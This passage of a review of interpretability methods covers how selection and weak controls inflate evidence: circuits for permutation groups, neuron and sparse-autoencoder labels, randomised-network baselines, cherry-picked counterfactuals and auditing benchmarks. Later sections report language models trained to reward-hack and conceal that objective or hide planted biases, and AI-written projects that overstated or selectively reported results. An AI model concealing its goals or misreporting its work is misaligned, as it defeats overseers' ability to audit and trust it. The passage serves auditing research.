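| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

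The changes had the same effects in both, though the noise did more damage to the second set of networks, which had trained for less time. The "strange property" appeared there too, with the loss falling from 0.071 to 0.0045. Wu and colleagues explain it by writing ReLU as half the sum plus half its absolute value:

$$\text{ReLU}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}s+\tfrac{1}{2}|s|$$

In the mechanism they propose, the first half cancels out across the neurons, so using the absolute value roughly doubles the useful signal and makes an already accurate network more confident.

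The coset account could have failed these tests, so passing them was some evidence that the S₅ networks used cosets. The evidence was weak, because networks that can't use cosets passed the tests too.

### The third explanation: points that change places

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how ReLU neurons could multiply 4 × 4 matrices. Stander and colleagues had explained why certain sums should be 0, but many sets of weights would satisfy that condition, including some that would make a poor network.

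An equilateral triangle illustrates the structure that both teams missed. It has six symmetries (three rotations, including the one that does nothing, and three reflections), and each one permutes its corners. The matrices for these symmetries form an irreducible representation of the group. They can move an ordinary point to six different places, but they move a corner only to one of the three corners. Similarly, the standard representation of S₅ permutes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a ρ-set.

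In the networks that fit this account, each ordered pair of points has its own neuron, or a few neurons that act together as one. The standard representation has five points, which makes 25 such neurons or groups. The inputs move the two points, and the neuron compares their new positions along a fixed direction. If the points coincide, the neuron outputs 0. Its input numbers come from matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input numbers have this form if and only if both observations hold.

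The new account also explains why networks learned the standard representation more often than another one with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest ρ-set for the other representation has 10 points, so it needs 100 neurons, while the standard representation needs 25. Wu and colleagues add that set size predicts the whole order in which networks favour the representations. This is weaker support, because Chughtai and colleagues had described three representations in the middle of that order as about equally common.

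### Turning the explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. They wrote a program that takes the network's weights and a label for each neuron, then builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, the program calculates the margin by which the idealised network's logit for the right answer exceeds the others, and the most that differences between the two networks' logits could reduce that margin. If the margin is 10 and the differences could reduce it by at most 6, the real network must also be right, so the input passes. If they could reduce it by 12, the real network's answer is not guaranteed to be right, so the input fails. The proportion of inputs that pass is the lower bound.

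A good explanation should also make the proof shorter than checking every input. In the idealised network, the logits depend only on how an answer differs from the correct one, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs and the program has to calculate it only once.

The team trained 100 networks on S₅:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
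| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not given |

The ρ-set proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but for most of the others its lower bound on accuracy was about 0. The coset bound was 0 for every network. Wu and colleagues say they could not get a useful bound from either earlier explanation, but they describe a program for computing a bound only for cosets.

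The 0% for cosets does not refute the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues wrote the program for their rivals' explanation as well as for their own, and they admit that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. They tried to make the test fair by training extra networks without the constant $w(z)$, which the coset explanation doesn't mention and which would have weakened its bound, but the bound was still 0.

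### What remained unexplained

When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that 45 of the 100 didn't match their description. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others the neurons didn't share a single direction. Without these 45, the average bound rises to 91.7%. The team chose this exclusion after seeing the bounds, but reported both averages. The excluded networks contributed almost nothing to the original 50.4% average, so the higher figure measures how well the proof works where the explanation holds, not how often it holds. The explanation failed slightly more often on S₄, where 48% of networks didn't match it, and much more often on A₅, a group of 60 permutations, where 78% didn't.

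Theorists have since studied why training produces such structures. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) examines networks that combine a whole sequence of elements. It derives that they learn the group's Fourier features, the components that correspond to its irreducible representations, in order of importance. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how training produces these features without their being specified in advance. The latter paper cites all three explanations together as evidence that representation theory is a useful language for these circuits. All three support that claim, but the citation omits the teams' disagreement about the mechanism.

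### Selected evidence or easy tests?

Nothing suggests that Chughtai and colleagues hid unfavourable results. They studied one network in most detail but also reported averages for seven groups, and they published findings that contradicted their expectations about which representations networks would learn. They did not resist criticism either. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

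Their tests were too easy to pass because a network that counted cosets would have looked much the same on them as one that multiplied matrices. Stander and colleagues recognised this problem and warned that several theories can fit the same observations, yet their own interventions had a similar weakness. Neither group ran its tests on a network known to work differently or worked out what a rival explanation would predict.

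### Why chosen examples cannot help a proof

The proof covers every possible input, so nobody can improve the bound by choosing favourable ones. Choosing favourable labels for the neurons can't raise the bound above the network's true accuracy either. Wrong labels usually make the idealised network differ more from the real one, which weakens the bound.

Wu and colleagues labelled the neurons several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the highest lower bound. With an ordinary faithfulness score, this could exaggerate the result, as when someone keeps the best of 1,000 random circuits. Choosing the highest bound is harmless here because the highest of several valid lower bounds is still valid. Researchers can still choose which networks and groups to report, and a different explanation might give an equally good bound.

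The method is hard to apply to large models because the proof has to allow for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), who developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, identify "compounding structureless noise" as a key challenge. Suppose that each of 128 neurons shifts a logit up or down at random by 0.01 from its ideal value. The total error will typically be about 0.11, but a proof that uses only the size of each error must allow for 1.28, in case they all go the same way. With a million neurons, the typical error is 10 and the worst case is 10,000. The researchers could calculate how the errors combine on each input, but that would take about as long as running the model on every input. For a language model, nobody could list all the inputs, and there is often no single correct next word to check against.

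## Neuron and feature labels, and the test on random networks

Nobody can check every input to a language model, so researchers often look at the inputs that activate one part of it most strongly and use this selected sample to give the part a label, such as "song titles". Several teams have also shown that common methods find convincing labels and patterns in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

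### How a neuron gets its label

To label a neuron, a researcher runs the model on a large collection of text, sorts the sentences by how strongly they activate the neuron, and reads the top ten or twenty. Whatever those sentences have in common becomes the label.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now often label features instead. They find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

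$$x\approx\sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one token, $d_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, and $z_j$ is how active that feature is. For any token, almost all the $z_j$ are zero.

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label, so researchers use a language model instead. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the language model reads up to 15 of the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description as its label. A second model is then given 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, and uses the label to guess which ones do. The label's score is the proportion of correct guesses.

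A label can describe the top examples perfectly and still mislead. Suppose that a neuron's activation averages 0 on ordinary sentences and 3 on song titles, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and that one sentence in 1,000 is a song title. In a million sentences, we would expect these numbers:

| Activation | Song titles | Other sentences | Share that are song titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 | 23 | 0.3 | 99% |
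| Above 4 | 159 | 32 | 83% |
| Above 3 | 500 | 1,349 | 27% |
| Above 2 | 841 | 22,727 | 4% |

A researcher who reads the top 20 will see almost only song titles. The neuron does respond more strongly to titles, so the label isn't false, but 96% of the sentences that activate the neuron above 2 are something else. Korznikov and colleagues' scoring would include some of these other sentences, because their 50 activating passages cover weak activations as well as strong ones.

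### One neuron in several datasets

The top examples also depend on which text the researcher searches. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In one dataset, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 suggested that it encoded song titles, or perhaps their unusual grammar. In other datasets, the top sentences followed different patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues called this an "interpretability illusion" and found it was common in BERT.

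Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested that a neuron may track a concept within one dataset without tracking it in text generally. A dataset contains only certain kinds of sentence, and the top examples are whichever of its sentences activate the neuron most. A researcher with a single dataset could read every sentence in it, leave nothing out, and still choose the wrong label. The team therefore recommended repeating such experiments on several datasets.

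*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that each make one particular next word more likely. It argues that these neurons probably avoid the illusion, because the prompts that most activated each one came from at least two of the collections in a varied dataset. Prompts from two collections are better evidence than prompts from one, but a neuron like the one in the table could pass the same check, which covers only the strongest activations.

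### Examples chosen from many candidates

Researchers also choose which neurons to report. In 2023 Stephen Casper, who works on interpretability and AI safety, criticised early research on circuits in image classifiers for this. A network contains an enormous number of possible groups of neurons, and he argued that researchers had picked a few coherent ones and explained how they worked without correcting for the number of candidates.

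Casper had also compared the pictures on the cover of a well-known article about visualising neurons with typical pictures from a public collection, and found the typical ones much harder to interpret. He didn't object to using chosen examples as hypotheses, and he thought later work on neurons that detect curves was thorough enough to leave little room for doubt. But he worried that if researchers judge methods by their best examples, they will develop methods that work well only in the best case.

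### When a chosen example is still good evidence

Chris Olah, who led much of that early research, and his Anthropic colleague Adam Jermyn defended qualitative evidence in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They give the example of Robert Hooke, who saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century. Even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them, his drawings would still be evidence of cells, because neither chance nor a faulty lens could produce so much detail. Olah and Jermyn call this kind of evidence "the signal of structure". They think the connections between curve detectors in one image classifier are another example, although people may disagree about how to interpret them.

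If noise would produce a certain pattern only once in a trillion attempts, a researcher who searches a million candidates and publishes only the best one has at most a one-in-a-million chance of finding that pattern in noise. If noise would produce it once in 1,000 attempts, the same search would find about a thousand examples. A cherry-picked example can therefore be good evidence, but only if it is so detailed that a search of that size would be very unlikely to find it in noise.

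Olah and Jermyn add that the structure must not come from anywhere else. Their example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that matter most to a classifier. These maps can look impressively detailed, but much of the detail may come from the picture itself.

Lists of top examples have the same weakness. Song titles resemble one another in any text, so a neuron that happens to respond to one will probably respond to others. A neuron's top twenty examples could therefore all be song titles even if the network had learned nothing about songs. Even if it had, this one neuron wouldn't tell us whether most neurons are so easy to label.

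In the essay, Olah and Jermyn also warn against trusting numbers too readily. In one Anthropic project, summary statistics made a change to autoencoder training look promising, until researchers examined the resulting features and found that the statistics were misleading. But Olah and Jermyn admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

### The dead salmon

Brain imaging had a similar problem with chance findings. In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis at the time divided the brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and tested each one separately. In the salmon, this analysis found voxels whose activity was significantly related to the photographs.

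With thousands of tests, some voxels will pass by luck, as in the earlier example of 20 analyses of pure noise. Researchers can prevent this by making the test stricter as the number of voxels grows. Bennett's group used the salmon to persuade other neuroscientists to do so.

In December 2025, Méloux and colleagues argued in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has the same kind of problem. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights and averaged its activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. The probe did better than chance on sentences not used in training.

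The comparison with the salmon is useful but imperfect. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so its result was due to chance. A random BERT still receives the words of the review, and "terrible" produces different activations from "wonderful". The probe may therefore have found real information about sentiment that the network passed on from its input. Correcting for the number of tests would not remove such a result.

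### Testing against randomised networks

Méloux and colleagues proposed a control that does address this. A researcher analyses the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on copies with random weights, and calculates

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{1+\text{number of random networks}}$$

The test used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.048. A trained network could reach significance only by beating all 20.

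They tried this on three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than the probes on random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** BERT's middle layers still passed, but the others didn't, and all the effects were much smaller than they had looked in comparison with guessing.
- **The location of places.** Here the probe predicted latitude and longitude from a place's name, using a small model called Pythia-160M. The final layers passed.

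BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the sentiment result. Its lead over the random networks was growing in the later layers, and the test will miss some real effects because a single random network that scores well by chance can make a real effect fail. Twenty networks are also too few to correct for the number of layers. With 12 layers, the usual correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004, which would require at least 239 random networks.

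The result also depends on what the researcher randomises. For the place names, Méloux and colleagues kept the model's trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. This tested whether the later layers add anything to the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings as well would have tested whether the model learned anything about places.

Méloux and colleagues consider this control a very low bar. A probe that beats random networks has found something that depends on training, but the model may not use it. The test also doesn't help choose between two explanations that fit the trained network equally well.

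### Saliency maps on random networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had used random networks to test saliency maps years earlier, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They explained the idea with the function $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ measure how much each input matters, so an explanation of the function should change if they do. The researchers replaced a network's weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively until the whole network was random, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals.

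Some maps hardly changed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose maps did not depend on what the network had learned. Such a map may trace the outline of a bird, as an edge detector would, without showing anything about how the network recognises birds.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the test's result depends on the pictures used. In a photograph with only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the right answer. With these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and gave visibly different maps for the random one, so it passed the test.

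Researchers still use the 2018 test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image classifier and found that randomising the weights changed the maps considerably. The paper presents this as evidence that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

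### Labels for features that nobody trained

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same control to sparse autoencoders, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained autoencoders on the normal version and on several versions with random weights, had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder, and scored the labels.

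In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each word's usual embedding with fresh random numbers every time the word appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance.

This suggests that the good labels came from the input words themselves. Even a random network starts from the same numbers whenever "Tuesday" appears in the input, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on that word. The language model labels the feature correctly and the label scores highly, even though the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder may be faithfully describing the simple things a random network does.

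They did find a difference that the scores had missed. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activations over different tokens:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features there represent more abstract ideas. In random models, it was usually lower and didn't rise in the same way. The average label score didn't show this difference, which supports Olah and Jermyn's warning about summary statistics.

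Other results are more favourable to the scores. A 2023 study at Anthropic found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their smaller models. In a study of chess-playing transformers, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They later changed the title to criticise the scores instead of the autoencoders, and the new title describes their evidence better.

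### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values. In another, they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. A third version started with random directions and let training adjust them, but only within a limit. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google:

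| Autoencoder | Share of variation reproduced | Score for editing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Activation weights fixed at random | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The two columns come from different types of autoencoder. The editing test changes features to make the model output, for example, that Paris is in Japan, without changing its other outputs about Paris.

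The labels for the version with limited adjustment scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well a single feature could detect a concept such as sentiment. At one setting, fixed random directions and fully trained ones both scored 0.70. But the test uses the best of more than 70,000 features for each concept, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many features, some will match a concept by luck.

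The paper's abstract says that the random baselines "match fully-trained SAEs", but the closest matches come mostly from the version with limited adjustment, which isn't very random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). This still lets a direction reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to its starting point. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so these autoencoders could have learned a lot. The main text reports that the versions with fixed random parts did clearly worse at reproducing activations and editing facts.

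A separate experiment with artificial data is stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Real features may be easier or harder to find than these artificial ones, which were independent of one another.

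Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and that their work is "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". One argument in defence of existing tests is that a small gap between trained and random autoencoders can still be informative. If a random autoencoder scores 0.69 and a trained one 0.72, training may have achieved most of the possible improvement, because a perfect autoencoder might score only 0.73.

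Researchers can use artificial data to check whether a benchmark distinguishes good autoencoders from bad ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 trained autoencoders with three deliberately damaged ones, two with random weights and one with shuffled directions. It also includes an "oracle" that has the true features built in. A good benchmark should rank the damaged autoencoders at the bottom and the oracle at the top, with a large enough gap between their scores to rank the rest.

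### Attribution graphs and their success rate

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used labelled features to explain how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered individual prompts. They drew attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the next word. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and its graph ran from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

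Lindsey and colleagues told readers that they had chosen their published examples from their successes. They estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the published cases, they had explained only a small part of what the model was doing. They were much more open than Millikan, who claimed to have published every drop, and a reader who knows about the failures won't assume that the method usually works.

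Lindsey and colleagues chose the prompts and judged for themselves whether an account was satisfying. A satisfying account can be wrong, so the quarter is not a measure of accuracy. In the Texas example, the experiment with California is better evidence than the label alone, because badly labelled features would be unlikely to produce the right capital. But the inserted features might have carried information about Sacramento as well as California, just as replacement activations supplied wrong answers in the athlete task.

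A control like those for probes and autoencoders would help readers interpret the success rate. The researchers could shuffle the labels on some graphs, mix these graphs with unaltered ones, and ask colleagues who don't know which is which to judge them. If the colleagues found a satisfying account in 5% of the shuffled graphs and 25% of the real ones, the labels would clearly be adding information. If the two figures were close, the colleagues could probably find a satisfying account of almost any graph.

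## Catching selected explanations: hidden choices, planted answers and automated investigators

When researchers give no warning like the one that came with the attribution graphs, readers have to work out for themselves whether an explanation was selected. They can look for traces of selection in the explanations, and they can test an investigator, human or automated, on a network whose workings they already know.

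### Cherry-picked counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed a model's decision. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two years longer. She might also have got it if she had been a man. Both statements can be true, and a bank that mentions only income and experience conceals the discrimination.

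This example comes from Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. They define cherry-picking relative to a procedure, which consists of a set of models $\mathcal{F}$, a set of search methods $\mathcal{A}$ and a rule for ranking the results. For a person $x$, the available explanations are

$$\mathcal{E}(x)=\{A_f(x) : f\in\mathcal{F},\ A\in\mathcal{A}\}$$

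where $A_f(x)$ is the explanation that method $A$ finds for model $f$. Any explanation that doesn't rank first among these counts as cherry-picked. This differs from the usual meaning of the word, because it takes no account of motive or of whether the example is typical. A provider who returned the second-best explanation by mistake would also have cherry-picked.

The weak point is the ranking rule. Hinns and colleagues imagine a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. Any of these changes would have got her the loan:

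| Change | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.04 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, age 31 | 3 | 1.02 |
| Income €35,000, male, age 32 | 3 | 1.47 |
| Income €30,000, permanent job, age 35 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Income €30,000, male, permanent job, age 35 | 4 | 1.80 |

The distance measures the overall size of the change after rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1. If the bank prefers the fewest changes, it must tell her that her sex mattered, but if it prefers the smallest distance, it can cite her job and age instead. Both rules are standard, so a bank that looks at the list before announcing its rule can make either explanation look correct. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", where the rule is chosen after the fact and the auditor never sees the choice being made.

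### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues consider auditors with three levels of access. An auditor with full access has the code, models, random seeds and ranking rule, as the provider states them. An auditor with partial access lacks some of these, and one with the lowest level of access has only the explanations.

They tested the two higher levels on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records. They used DiCE, a search method that tries random changes until the decision flips. Their hypothetical provider ran DiCE with ten random seeds for each person but avoided any explanation that changed sex, marital status or family relationship.

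When the provider claimed to choose the smallest distance, an auditor with full access could catch him by checking ten people, because some of his explanations were not the closest available. When he claimed to choose the fewest changes, checking the same ten people revealed nothing, because several explanations often tied and he could pick one that left the sensitive features unchanged. Eight of the first 100 people had explanations worse than the best available. If 8% of cases reveal the selection, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 43% chance of missing it, and one who checks 50 has less than a 2% chance.

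Detection is much harder when the provider doesn't report its random seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs with different seeds. In each pair, one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 of the pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average across 500 people. DiCE stops at the first change that works, so ruling out some features can lead it to a change that involves fewer. An auditor who sees one average therefore can't tell whether the provider withheld explanations or just had an unlucky seed.

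These experiments used general measures of quality, such as the number of changes. An auditor who suspected sex discrimination could instead count how many explanations change the sex feature. If DiCE normally changed it in 5% of explanations, there would be a less than 1% chance that none of 100 explanations changed it. But she would need to know which feature to count and how often the stated procedure normally changes it.

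An auditor who sees only the explanations can hardly ever prove anything. One exception is when a provider claims to use a simple linear model of income and sex, but its explanations imply that a higher income helps women and harms men, which is impossible in such a model.

Even an auditor with full access who reruns the stated procedure and gets the same explanation learns only that the procedure can produce it, not how many other procedures the provider tried first. Hinns and colleagues therefore want providers to fix the seeds, the ranking rule and the amount of computation beforehand, as in preregistration. They also want industries such as banking to agree on common standards. This would leave less room for selection, but someone would still have to choose a good rule. The distance rule treats a change of sex as being as large as a change from the lowest income in the table to the highest,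 so it could hide discrimination even if a regulator had fixed it in advance.

### Networks with a built-in algorithm

Interpretability researchers can also select among seeds, search methods and scores. An examiner can give them a problem with a known answer instead of looking for traces of this selection in their results. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends asking how likely a method is to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent, and suggests testing this on systems whose design is known.

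A tool called Tracr makes such systems by turning written programs into transformers. Its networks differ greatly from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero. A search method could do well on them by exploiting those zeros.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes 86 more realistic networks, 85 of them trained on algorithms from Tracr programs. The researchers assigned each step of the algorithm to particular components. During training, they repeatedly replaced a component's activation with its value from another input, and penalised the network unless its output changed as it should under the algorithm. An earlier version of this training did not constrain the remaining components, so they could perform part of the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues replaced those components' activations too, and penalised any change in the output.

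They used 16 of the networks to compare five methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections one by one, clearly beat a method that selects whole components (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison of the two had given a much less clear result. EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, competed strongly with ACDC, while its simpler predecessor, EAP, did poorly.

To check how realistic the networks were, Gupta and colleagues trained ordinary networks on 11 of the same tasks. When they ablated components, the InterpBench networks' accuracy tracked the ordinary networks' accuracy more closely than the Tracr networks' did. But each InterpBench network is small and performs one task, and its training discourages the redundancy that researchers keep finding in GPT-2. A method that fails on these networks will probably fail on a language model too, but a method may succeed on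 them only because they are easier to interpret.

The remaining network contains a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. A method that finds the circuit there can detect one when it exists, but this doesn't tell us whether GPT-2 uses the circuit.

### Models with a hidden objective

Examiners can plant a behaviour in a full-sized language model too. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers want, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The same teams can't repeat the test, because they now know the objective.

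Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of the language model Llama 3.3. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent questioned a model, sometimes with extra tools, and then made ten guesses. A second language model judged whether any of them was right. These are some of the average success rates:

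| Agent's tools | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Tools that look inside the model helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that only use its outputs. In one case, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders, up from 1, but in 15 with automatically written texts.

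Extra evidence could also mislead the agent. When it read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of these runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries. Models altered to be more honest often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

The scores measure how often the agent found a planted behaviour, but not how often it would report one in a model that had none. Every model tested had a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses did not lower the score if the tenth was right. Running the agent on models with nothing planted in them would measure how often it raises false alarms.

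We also don't know how well the results apply to behaviour that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a narrow round of training may leave unusually clear traces. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 22.2% for one combination of training methods to 51.3% for another, and nobody knows which is closer to behaviour that arises naturally.

### An agent scored against six published circuits

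Most circuits in language models have no planted answer, so people who build automated investigators often compare their findings with published research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent from the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it against six published circuit analyses, including two of the indirect-object task. They told the agent which heads and MLPs belonged to each circuit. It had to design experiments, describe what each component does, and group components with the same function.

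Another language model, GPT-5, matched each description to one of the published ones. By this measure the agent did fairly well, although its descriptions rarely matched the papers' completely. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments did about as well.

Some of the matching was easy. The published Greater-Than circuit has only two groups, one made entirely of attention heads and the other entirely of MLPs, so a judge choosing at random would be right half the time.

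Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude to describe the indirect-object circuit without running any experiments. It listed the groups of heads, their roles and the individual head numbers. GPT-5 had also memorised parts of the paper on the circuit, so both the investigator and the judge had already been exposed to the published answer. The agent's analysis had given no sign of this, as it mostly avoided the paper's vocabulary and still contained mistakes.

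To find out whether Claude was relying on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply. Memory alone therefore can't explain its performance. Below 70%, it may have filled the gaps from memory or recognised the real pattern despite the noise. Renumbering the heads would be a better test, because an agent that remembered head 9.9 as a name mover would then describe the wrong head.

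### When the answer key is wrong

In some disagreements, the published explanation was the weaker one. An earlier study had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, meaning it attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label may still fit the indirect-object prompts better than ordinary text, but it is at best incomplete. The researchers found similar problems with several heads in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box.

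The scoring counted such disagreements as the agent's errors. Suppose that a set of papers describes 100 heads, 80 of them correctly. An agent that describes all 100 correctly will score 80%, while one that has memorised the papers will score 100%. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring agent will have chosen the worse investigator. If she then reports that an independent system confirmed the papers, their 20 mistakes will look better supported. This can happen even if everyone is honest and no one favours the published account.

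Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need an answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured the effect of swapping every pair of heads and calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when heads are more interchangeable with their own group than with the nearest other group:

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's average | Agent's best |
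|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups can now be outscored, and in three tasks the agent's best attempt did outscore them. But each of those was the best of 15 attempts, chosen using the same score that was then used to rank it, and the agent's average was below the published score in every task. The test also covers only the grouping, so researchers could group the right heads together and still be wrong about what those heads do.

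### What interpretability teams run and what they report

No study appears to have compared the experiments that interpretability teams ran with those they reported, the way Turner and colleagues did for antidepressant trials. So there is no direct evidence of how common selective reporting is in this field.

The closest work compares papers with their accompanying code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to rerun and check 30 interpretability projects, 10 by people and 20 by other AI agents. One of the human projects, on removing concepts from language models, was missing the code for two reported experiments, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers ran them.

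The AI-written projects had stranger problems. One concluded that its results strongly supported the usual account of the indirect-object task, although its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Bai and colleagues suspect that agents in such cases may be repeating what they remember from published work. Another project measured its main score on only the first 20 examples and didn't mention this. The selection made the result look worse, since the score was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full dataset.

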